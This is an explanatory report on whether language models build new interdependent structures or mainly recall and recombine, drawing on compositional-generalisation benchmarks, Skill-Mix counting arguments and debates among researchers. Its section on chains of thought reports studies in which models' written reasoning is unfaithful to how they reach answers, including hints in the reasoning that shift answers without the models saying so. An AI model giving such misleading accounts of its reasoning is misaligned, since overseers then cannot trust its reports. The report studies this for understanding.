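# Can large language models build complex new structures, or only recall and recombine small pieces?

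## What the question asks

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from an enormous amount of text and can reproduce more facts and techniques than any one person knows. Researchers disagree about what else the models can do with this material. On one view, a model recalls pieces of what it has read and joins a few of them, but cannot assemble many pieces into a large, unusual whole whose parts depend on one another. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expresses this doubt when he asks why systems that have memorised so much make so few discoveries by connecting it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the models instead do what he calls approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles stored solutions without running a reasoning procedure. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right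 for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

The opposing view rests on what the models have produced. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem. Models have also built exploit chains, which are sequences of software flaws in which each step supplies what the next one needs. A third view accepts that models assemble such things, but attributes their success to broad knowledge and tireless search, and holds that they are weak at judging which lines are worth following. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody denies that the models produce significant and correct results. The dispute is over how they do so, which affects what to expect next. A system that composes should be able to continue when there are no near-matches to retrieve, but one that relies on retrieving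 them should fail.

### Models, harnesses and verifiers

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or fragments.) An algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable next time. Training repeats this over a vast amount of text. No engineer enters facts or grammar by hand; as Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to chatGPT*, the network develops whatever internal representations help with its task. This leaves the dispute open, because a network can memorise passages that recur often, but when texts vary too much to memorise,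 as sums with large numbers do, good prediction requires learning something closer to the rule.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt asked for worked steps. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to produce such steps unprompted. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that ended in right answers more likely. Each result the model writes down becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a long calculation need not happen in one pass through the network. But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model,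 so reading it is not enough to establish how the model reached its answer.

Models often work inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives them tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks. One kind of check is a verifier, a procedure that determines whether a result is correct. For a program, running it may be enough. For a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean checks each step mechanically. A verifier can make even a low success rate useful. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred and the attempts are independent, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is about 63 percent for a hundred attempts and above 99 percent for five hundred. A verifier can pick out the correct attempt, which makes the system as a whole look competent, whereas without one somebody has to find the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

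### From recall to interlocking structure

Recall means producing a fact, technique or solution that was in the training data, possibly reworded, such as the fact that the 9:15 train from Paris goes to Lyon. Recombination means putting known pieces together where the choice of one hardly affects the choice of the others, as in a list of ten towns worth a visit. Composition means putting pieces together so that the output or properties of one meet the requirements of the next. A train journey with three changes is a composition, since each train has to reach the connecting station before the next one leaves. An interlocking structure is a whole whose parts constrain one another, so that changing one part forces changes in others. In the timetable of a busy rail network, for example, moving one train by ten minutes makes another lose its platform or its connection, and fixing that disrupts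 trains on other lines.

The distinction matters because of what dependence does to search. Take a whole with ten parts and ten options for each part, where exactly one combination works. If a test exists for each part alone, ten trials at most settle a part and 100 settle the whole. If the only test is of the finished whole, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and an unlucky search goes through all of them. At one trial a second, the first search takes under two minutes and the second up to 317 years. Intermediate cases exist too:

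| What a single test can check | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|
| One part | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Two parts together | 5 × 10² = 500 |
| Five parts together | 2 × 10⁵ = 200,000 |
| Only the whole | 10¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000 |

A combination lock with ten dials can belong at either end of the table, depending on whether each dial clicks at its correct digit. But even without clicks, each dial has a correct digit. In an interlocking structure, a part may have no correct setting until the others are set, in which case it is impossible to test that part alone. Proofs are somewhere in between. A checker can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, and often only the finished proof shows which steps were useful.

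We can picture all the lines of attack on a problem as a search tree that branches at each choice. Knowledge makes it possible to prune the tree, which means dropping unpromising branches without exploring them. If experience rules out eight of the ten options for each of ten parts, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain, which a computer can try in moments. So when a model solves a problem with ten billion possible combinations, we can't infer much about the method from the success alone. The model may have known which options to ignore, the problem may have allowed partial tests that nobody had noticed, or the computer may have tried a very large number of combinations.

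### Size, dependence and novelty

Arguments about language models tend to treat size, dependence between parts, and novelty as a single property, complexity. They come apart easily.

A phrase book is large, but its sentences are stock sentences that don't depend on one another. A misprint on page 12 does not affect page 13. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a learner can master any part of such a book without learning the rest.

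The parts of the classic proof that √2 is irrational depend on one another, though the proof is only a few lines long and more than two thousand years old. It starts from the assumption that √2 equals a fraction in lowest terms, then shows that the top and bottom must both be even, which is impossible for a fraction in lowest terms. Without "in lowest terms" in the assumption, there would be no contradiction.

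A text can be new without being complex. Six words drawn at random from a dictionary of 50,000 almost certainly form a sequence nobody has written before, because there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible sequences. But the sequence is short, and replacing one word affects nothing else in it.

The evidence that bears on the dispute is therefore output that is new and whose parts depend on one another, preferably output that is fairly large. A program of 100,000 lines is weak evidence if it consists of familiar routines that hardly interact, and so is a single sentence that no one has written before.

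### New pieces, new combinations, new methods

In this report, something is new if it is absent from the model's training data. The pieces, their combination or the method can be new. Distinctions drawn by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, help to separate these cases. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, first distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. Historical novelty is the safer evidence that a language model's output was absent from its training data, because if nobody had ever proved a theorem, the data contained no proof of it. A model may also produce something absent from its data that somebody worked out decades ago and never published. A proof that is new in history may still consist of old lemmas and follow an old method.

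Boden then distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity works within what she calls a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, and finds ideas that the rules allow but nobody has had before. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Exploration can produce new pieces, such as a new lemma or a new molecule, without changing the method. Transformational creativity, the clearest case of a new method, changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a closed ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

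*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the three kinds as operations in a search: take structure from a new source, try a new candidate under the present rules, or change the rules that decide which candidates count. This makes them easier to apply to a machine's output, although the last two are not sharply distinct. Boden concedes that any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial. She adds that the vast majority of work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory, and that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that rarer transformations had created. A critic who accepts only transformation as real creation therefore sets a standard that most human research does not meet.

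She thought that combination, the easiest of the three kinds for people, was the hardest for AI. A computer could produce new combinations of stored concepts endlessly, but it lacked the rich knowledge of the world that an adult has, which it needed to generate and prune them so that many were worth having. Language models have since acquired that kind of knowledge, but people who hold the third of the three views doubt whether they have also become good at pruning.

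### Systematicity and the SCAN test

Fodor and Pylyshyn used the phrase book in an older argument about whether neural networks could explain the mind. They started from a property they called systematicity, which means that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", though someone who had learned English as a phrase book might. The natural explanation is that speakers build both sentences from the same parts by the same rules, and that thoughts have parts in the same way. Neural networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described them, learn statistical associations and have no such parts. They allowed that a network could imitate a conventional symbol-processing computer, but then the symbol processing would be the real explanation and the network only the machinery that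 runs it. As Russin and colleagues recount, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that the argument proves too much, because it relies on features that those imitating networks share and so would show that they lack systematicity too.

Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows how to tell the two kinds of learner apart by their behaviour. A toy language has 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and how to join them, and the other has memorised the 100 sentences separately. They behave identically until a new name turns up in a single sentence. Only the first speaker can then use the name with every other predicate.

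Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test on this principle. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in a miniature English of 13 words, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. They trained recurrent networks, then a leading design for text, on some of the commands and tested them on the others. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8 percent of the unseen ones right. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network got 1.2 percent right on commands such as "jump twice". On commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8 percent.

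One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Including 8 combined uses of "jump" in training raised the score of the best network on the "jump" test to 38.3 percent, and including 32 raised it to 88.4 percent. A learner with a rule for "twice" would have needed none. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could mix and match constructions close to those in training, which is roughly recombination, but could not extract the rule. They also acknowledged that the test was harsh. A network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little basis for classing it with "walk", a handicap that models trained on internet text do not have.

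Later work found the same gap in transformers, the design behind today's language models. On COGS, a successor to SCAN in which a model must produce the logical form of English sentences, transformers scored 96 to 99 percent on familiar patterns and 16 to 35 percent on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). In an early criticism of SCAN, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success in one direction did not ensure success in the other. Specialised methods eventually reached near-perfect scores on both SCAN and COGS. However, many of them need extra training data or drastic changes of architecture that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks, according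 to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025).

Two of the repairs bear directly on language models. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on a long stream of tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so the network had to infer them from a few examples rather than memorise them. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for the same architecture with ordinary training. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks need built-in symbols to compose. But the same method got every item wrong on the test with longer sequences, so the network had learned only the kind of generalization it had practised.

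The other repair needed no training. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave SCAN's longer-sequence test to a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It scored 16.7 percent with ordinary examples in the prompt, and examples with written-out reasoning did not help (16.2 percent). Then they added examples of how to split a long command into short ones, and had the model solve the short ones in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. The score rose to 99.7 percent. SCAN had been public for years, so the model might have seen the answers in training, but if it had memorized them, it would probably have scored higher than 16.7 percent with ordinary examples. The more serious reservation is that people designed the decomposition, so the experiment shows that the model can compose reliably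 once it has been shown how to split the problem.

Tests of this type have become hard to interpret for models that have read most of what is online, because a combination that the testers held back may well have occurred in pretraining. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this problem combination leakage and tests whether models can state the rule instead. Each input was a string of four letters, and each letter determined four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. The model saw all 16 possible cases and had to write a program that generates them. When each letter governed one row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 out of 100 for exploiting the structure. When each letter governed four scattered cells, it scored 0.7. Its programs still made almost no errors, but they were nearly as long as a plain list of the 16 answers, so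 the model resembled Evans's second speaker. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not describe the systems of late 2026.

It is also unclear what counts as a "new combination". In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of simple functions and tested them on sequences absent from training. Some of these unseen sequences compute nothing new. For example, sorting a string and then keeping only its vowels gives the same result as doing the two in reverse order. Models trained only on final answers did well on such sequences but fell to near zero when the sequence as a whole computed a function absent from training. When the functions were chosen so that no two sequences computed the same function, these models scored zero even on sequences of two, while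 models trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose calling a combination new only if its overall effect is new. Even the models that wrote out each step became less accurate when functions appeared in positions they had rarely occupied in training.

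## The case that models mostly recall and recombine

In 2023, Patel asked why models that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge have not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thinks a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this suggests a cure. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives the question in full. Tabarrok had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had heard no good answer from anyone.

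The words "a single" are out of date, because OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The comparison with a well-read person still holds, because people had posed that problem decades earlier, whereas the person Patel imagines notices something nobody asked about.

The sceptical case that has grown up around the question has four premises:

1. According to Patel, anyone who had memorised as much as a language model would make discoveries by connecting it, and the models have made hardly any.
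2. Kambhampati holds that the text a reasoning model writes before its answer is not a derivation of the answer. It only makes the model more likely to retrieve something close to a stored solution.
3. The AI researchers François Chollet and Jeremy Howard hold that a network fitted to data can interpolate between its training examples but fails outside them.
4. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that large advances need new concepts, and that models lack the ability to form concepts and reshape them.

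If all these premises are right, models mostly recall and recombine. But the premises don't depend on one another. A model could write nonsense before its answers and still handle unfamiliar problems. It could also reason flawlessly with terms that people invented but never invent any itself.

### Knowledge without discoveries

The essayist Gwern Branwen tried to answer Patel in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). He suggests that models lack continual learning and background thought, which human researchers have. Developers fix a model's weights after training, so the model retains nothing of what it later works out. Gwern compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and knows of no one with that condition who produced major new work. A model also computes only when prompted, while people keep thinking even when asleep, and can have an idea about something they have not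 considered for years.

Gwern also sketches a possible substitute for background thought. A program draws two random facts from a store, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and another model scores the result. Good ideas go into the store, where later draws can combine them with others. The scheme depends on ideas being easier to judge than to generate. It would be expensive, since a store of a million facts contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and nearly all of them are worthless. His rough upper bound is twenty times the cost of ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

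This loop builds larger combinations out of pairs. If A and B make something interesting together, the loop can later combine the result with C. It would miss a structure whose parts are uninteresting until all of them are in place, which is the interlocking case. Gwern acknowledges this gap but suspects that such structures are too rare to be worth searching for.

In October 2025, an apparent run of discoveries by GPT-5 turned out to be retrieval. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post. The episode is a good reason to search the literature before calling a result new.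 It is weaker evidence about what models can do, because finding an existing answer doesn't show that a model couldn't have produced one itself.

The unit distance proof is evidence against half of Gwern's explanation. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned its way to the proof as a human would, without a proof checker, citing its chain of thought. If he is right, notes made within a single task were enough memory for at least one major discovery, and the model did not need to keep learning afterwards. The proof is weaker evidence against the other half, about background thought, because somebody still had to choose the problem. Tabarrok's quip also now looks more accurate than his later doubts.

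The weakest part of Patel's premise is the imaginary person. Nobody has memorised that much, so we can only guess how many discoveries such a person would make, and the guess may well be too high. A reader commenting on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a collection of interview excerpts from March 2026, points out that hard problems usually need three to five ideas at once, and that several groups often solve a problem almost simultaneously when the last idea arrives. If discovery tends to work this way, people have already made most of the easy connections between well-known facts.

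### What the chain of thought does

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that writing out a correct derivation is harder for a language model than guessing the solution, so it would be strange if the model learned to do the harder thing first. He compares the intermediate text a model writes before its answer to words that people mumble to jog their memory, which can work even if they make little sense.

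His group tested whether the text has to make sense. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Every example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm, A*, exploring it, and a correct path. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of the distance already travelled and an estimate of the distance left. The record lists each cell that A* considers or finishes with, so a program can check whether a record is valid. The researchers then trained another network on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

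| What the training examples contained | Correct paths, new mazes of the trained type | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze and path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Maze, its own search record, path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Maze, another maze's record, path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record before a correct path, yet it did slightly better than the network trained on valid records. After reinforcement learning, the difference was larger. On the type of problem they were trained on, the swapped-record network scored 99.5 percent and the valid-record network 89.6 percent. As the researchers raised the share of swapped records, accuracy fell and then recovered, so they infer that it matters more for the records to be consistent than correct. They got largely the same results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model with eight billion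 weights. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the experiment with school-level word problems and networks the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Networks trained on swapped solutions still correctly answered 82 percent of problems of familiar kinds.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests a more extreme version, in which dots replace the words altogether. A network with 34 million weights had to decide whether a list of number tuples contains three that add up to zero (modulo 10, in every position). It could not learn to do this when it had to answer at once, but it reached 100 percent accuracy when it could first write a row of dots. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another place to compute something, such as the sum of one pair, and the network can use all of these results in its final answer.

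The third kind of evidence comes from much larger models. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer. They changed the numbers in one step slightly and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, because a step may matter only when the others don't already supply the same information. A step's score is the average size of the two shifts:

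score = ½ (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

A step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

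It is uncertain how much of this applies to the best models. The maze and dot experiments used tiny networks with special training. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 trillion weights, but only ones whose weights anyone can download. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw chains of thought, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on their products. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead of the raw chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results on small open models may not carry over to the best ones. Bubeck dismissed the sceptical papers of 2025, especially the puzzle study by researchers at Apple, as results about obsolete models.

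Filler text such as dots, at least, does seem to help newer models. Pfau and colleagues noted that it did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes later work by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that newer models benefit without any special training. With 300 tokens of irrelevant counting, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked facts rose from 18 to 34 percent.

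I think this is strong evidence that the visible text is an unreliable account of how a model reached its answer, but much weaker evidence for retrieval. The mazes in the first column of the table have no loops, so exactly one route joins start and goal, and moving a single wall can change the whole route. More than 10¹⁰⁰ such mazes exist, so a network that solves 99.5 percent of new ones is not looking up stored paths, whatever it writes beforehand. Kambhampati describes models as "stitching together" a plausible result, and perhaps the network does retrieve fragments of paths. But if each fragment has to begin where the previous one ended, joining them is a form of composition.

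The dots support the same conclusion, since they help only if the network computes something while it writes them. But Pfau and colleagues explain that filler text makes room for calculations that can run in parallel, not for long calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. For those, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Filler text is therefore least likely to be enough for compositional problems.

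Other experiments confirm that the content of the text often matters. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the high-scoring steps quickly ruined accuracy. By their figures, 40 to 70 percent of the steps affected the answer, on problems that may have been too easy to need them all. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models changed their answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares wordy and concise versions of the same reasoning in 25 models. For nearly all the reasoning models, extra length made no difference, and where it helped, the gain came from added checking. This is compatible with the results on dots, since padding can help a model that would otherwise answer immediately but adds little once a model has written adequate reasoning.

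Kambhampati's published position is narrower than the claim that models do approximate retrieval. In *Position*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that intermediate text improves performance. They object to reading that text as a record of thought, but not to research into how it helps the model. Retrieval is his working hypothesis about what happens instead. In his latest statements, to Quanta Magazine in July 2026, he called these "wondrous times" and said that models "probably are not learning the algorithm" most of the time. The swapped-record experiment can't settle whether models learn the algorithm, because an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* concedes.

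### Interpolation and its limits

Chollet, who created the Keras software library, objects to the learning method itself. In June 2024 he told the physicist Sean Carroll that a language model is a big curve fitted to data in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training bends the curve towards the data points, and the model answers a new query with a value between them. On this account, a model cannot learn a rule that covers a whole class of cases, so developers employ thousands of people to correct its mistakes point by point. He argued that models look creative only because no user has read everything they were trained on. "LLMs cannot invent anything", Chollet said, but he thought open-ended search methods could, such as genetic algorithms, which vary and select candidates over many generations.

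Chollet also devised ARC, a set of logic puzzles meant to be absent from any training data. At the time of the interview, people solved about 80 percent of them and language models typically solved 20 or 30 percent, but those scores predate reasoning models. Chollet (2025) is more specific in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, saying that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization", which leaves open what other kinds of training can do. In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to navigate unfamiliar environments. People could master it but most AI systems at the time could not, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*.

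Howard helped establish the method behind today's models, which is to train a network on general text and then adapt it. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview recorded in February 2026, he argues that models mostly recall and recombine, but he concedes more than Chollet does. He says models are good at combining remembered things in interesting ways, and that Boden might be shocked at how far this goes when the material is everything people have written. Nobody yet knows the limits of interpolation on that scale. But in his research and development work, he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day. He takes this to mean that the conversation has moved beyond what the training data covers.

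Howard's best example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Anthropic had Claude write a compiler for the C language in Rust, another programming language, and called it a clean-room job because Claude had no access to existing compiler code while it worked. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* quotes his objection that LLVM, Chris Lattner's widely used compiler framework, was in the training data many times over. Claude's compiler shares a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that, Howard says, nobody else made. Howard calls the result style transfer. Mathematicians have told him that the proofs for the Erdős problems that models did solve also mash together closely related results. He predicts that nobody will be able to hand truly original design work to a language model. Nick R.J. (2026), in *Highlights from the MLST podcast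 with Jeremy Howard*, records him saying there is "no theoretical reason" to expect otherwise. He said this about three months before the unit distance proof.

The shared mistake is good evidence of recall, since two designers rarely make the same odd choice independently. But it involves only one piece of the compiler, so we can learn little from it about how Claude made the pieces work together. The maze experiment supports Howard better. The network that solved 99.5 percent of mazes of the type it was trained on solved 0.4 percent of mazes with randomly scattered walls. The network was small and was trained on only one type of maze, but it clearly had not learned a general method for solving mazes.

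The problem with this premise is the word "outside". Chollet gave it an exact meaning when he told Carroll that models cannot leave the convex hull of their training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For example, objects can be described by two features, red and square, each 0 or 1. If the data contain a grey circle (0, 0), a red circle (1, 0) and a grey square (0, 1), the two coordinates of any weighted average add up to at most 1. A red square is (1, 1), which adds up to 2, so it lies outside the hull. With 30 such features there are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and if just one is missing from the data, it lies outside the hull of all the others.

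On this reading, the premise is false, because models routinely join two familiar features for the first time. Chollet can reply that he meant the hull of the network's internal representations, where training may have put the red square somewhere between known points. That could be true, but then nobody can tell from the data whether a task is inside or outside the hull. A reader of the Howard excerpts makes the same complaint, arguing that if "inside" includes everything that abstract recombination can reach, we can tell that a task was outside only after a model fails at it. The premise would be useful only if we could use it to predict which tasks models will fail at.

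### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen thinks models can get a long way by manipulating expressions wherever people have already settled on the right concepts, and new theorems of that kind do not impress him much. He thinks they lack a deeper understanding, which a system would show by finding new instances of an idea in an unrelated field, or by reshaping the idea to fit new facts about it. New definitions alone would not be enough, because a short program could print thousands of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be useful.

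Benson-Tilsen once proposed training a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then explaining the concept with a few examples and testing whether the model could answer questions about it. He would have been surprised if it could. A reader replied that a reasoning model, given several suitable problems, would probably notice by itself that **r** × **p**, the cross product of position and momentum, kept appearing. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would not surprise him much after all, and called his own example confused because it was unclear what one would have to delete. The cross product is itself a concept, and physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined that operation.

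In 2026 another reader asked whether the open problems that models had since solved had changed his mind. He replied that they had changed it very little, though he had not examined the results. He said that inventing a concept mathematicians find interesting is a much narrower achievement than proving something new. He now considers it plausible that models will form some concepts in a partial or impoverished way, but he would still be surprised if they produced many concepts as useful as the ones people make.

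Benson-Tilsen's premise is the hardest of the four to refute, mainly because it is so hard to test. Angular momentum, for example, is a combination of two older quantities. It became important because it stays constant in many situations and simplifies many problems, which people learned by using it over generations. So we can't distinguish a new concept from a new combination by inspecting a model's output when it first appears. A fairer test is whether mathematicians and scientists go on to use what a model has introduced, which takes time to find out even for concepts that people invent. Benson-Tilsen sets a similar threshold. He would take notice if a model made concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them.

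## The case that models compose new wholes

Supporters of this view can accept Benson-Tilsen's point that models work with terms people invented, because their argument doesn't depend on models forming concepts. They can argue that some model outputs have many interdependent parts, were not in the training data, and would almost never result from choosing each part without regard to the others. So either the model composed these outputs, or the larger system that includes the harness and verifier did.

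The strength of this evidence depends on how many choices the model's knowledge left open. Suppose a proof needs 40 choices, the model has narrowed each to two plausible options, and only one combination works. Guessing each choice independently would find the proof about once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, or roughly a trillion. If a model finds it within a hundred attempts, guessing is not a plausible explanation. With only ten choices, guessing would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, so a thousand guesses checked by a verifier would find the proof 62 percent of the time without any composition.

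Different opponents reject different steps:

| Step in the argument | Who rejects it, and why |
|---|---|
| The parts depend on one another | Anyone who thinks large AI-written programs are mostly routine code whose pieces barely interact |
| The output is new | Howard, who points to close relatives in the training data, and Chollet, who thinks models only produce values between known points |
| Independent choices would fail | People who credit search, since enough attempts can make up for poor choices |
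| The model did the composing | People who credit the harness, the verifier or whoever framed the problem |

Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval reveals a gap in this argument. A model could retrieve an old proof whose 40 choices already fit together and change two of them. The result would be new, its parts would depend on one another, and independent guesses would never have produced it, yet the model would have composed very little. To show that a model composed a new whole, its output has to differ from everything in the training data in many places that depend on one another. Benson-Tilsen could accept that models can produce such outputs, because he thinks doing so is a lesser ability than forming concepts.

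### Counting combinations

It is hard to show that any particular text is new to a model, because developers rarely publish their training data. In 2023 a group around Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried counting instead. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to pick five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains at most about 5 × 10¹⁰ sentences by the group's estimate. Even if every sentence illustrated a different set of five skills, the collection would cover only 0.6 percent of the possible sets. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a model competent at even 10 percent of these sets must handle some that were absent from its training text.

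They also give a reason to expect such competence. Their theory treats each passage as the product of a few skills drawn at random, and tests understanding with multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might have to choose who "they" are in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" are the councilmen, but a weak model may give each group a probability of one half. Mistakes of this kind make up the avoidable part of a model's prediction error, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of language. Measurements of earlier models imply that the avoidable part falls by about half when the network and its training data both grow tenfold.

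The theory then predicts, roughly, that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. In simplified form, the reasoning is that if a model fails at one skill with a small probability p, it fails somewhere in a set of k skills with a probability of about k × p, so halving p allows k to double with no loss of reliability. The full proof uses random graphs and relies on two assumptions that nobody has verified directly: that text mixes skills at random, and that errors on the questions track the avoidable prediction error. The theory also doesn't define what it means to "combine" skills, so a passage that merely contains five skills counts the same as one in which each skill depends on the other four.

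In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the counting argument into a writing test. They compiled 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). They also chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. A grader, usually GPT-4, awards one point for each skill illustrated and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the limit. The test is not easy for people either, as the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

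Here is the percentage of skill sets for which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts:

| Skills requested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The strict version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name. Yu and colleagues used it to estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new. In RedPajama, the remaining skills have an average frequency of at most 0.0144 and the topics of at most 0.0022. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a given topic and a given set of five skills is at most

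0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 percent of the skill combinations had appeared before. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent, so at least about five in every twelve of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1 percent of the combinations had appeared before, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent.

This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. If sets of five skills occur together 1.7 times as often as independence implies, the evidence at five skills disappears. The corresponding factor at six skills is about 80, but the test used no more than 100 combinations, so the 8 percent success rate represents at most eight successes. GPT-4 also graded its own work, and the researchers noticed that graders favoured models from their own family.

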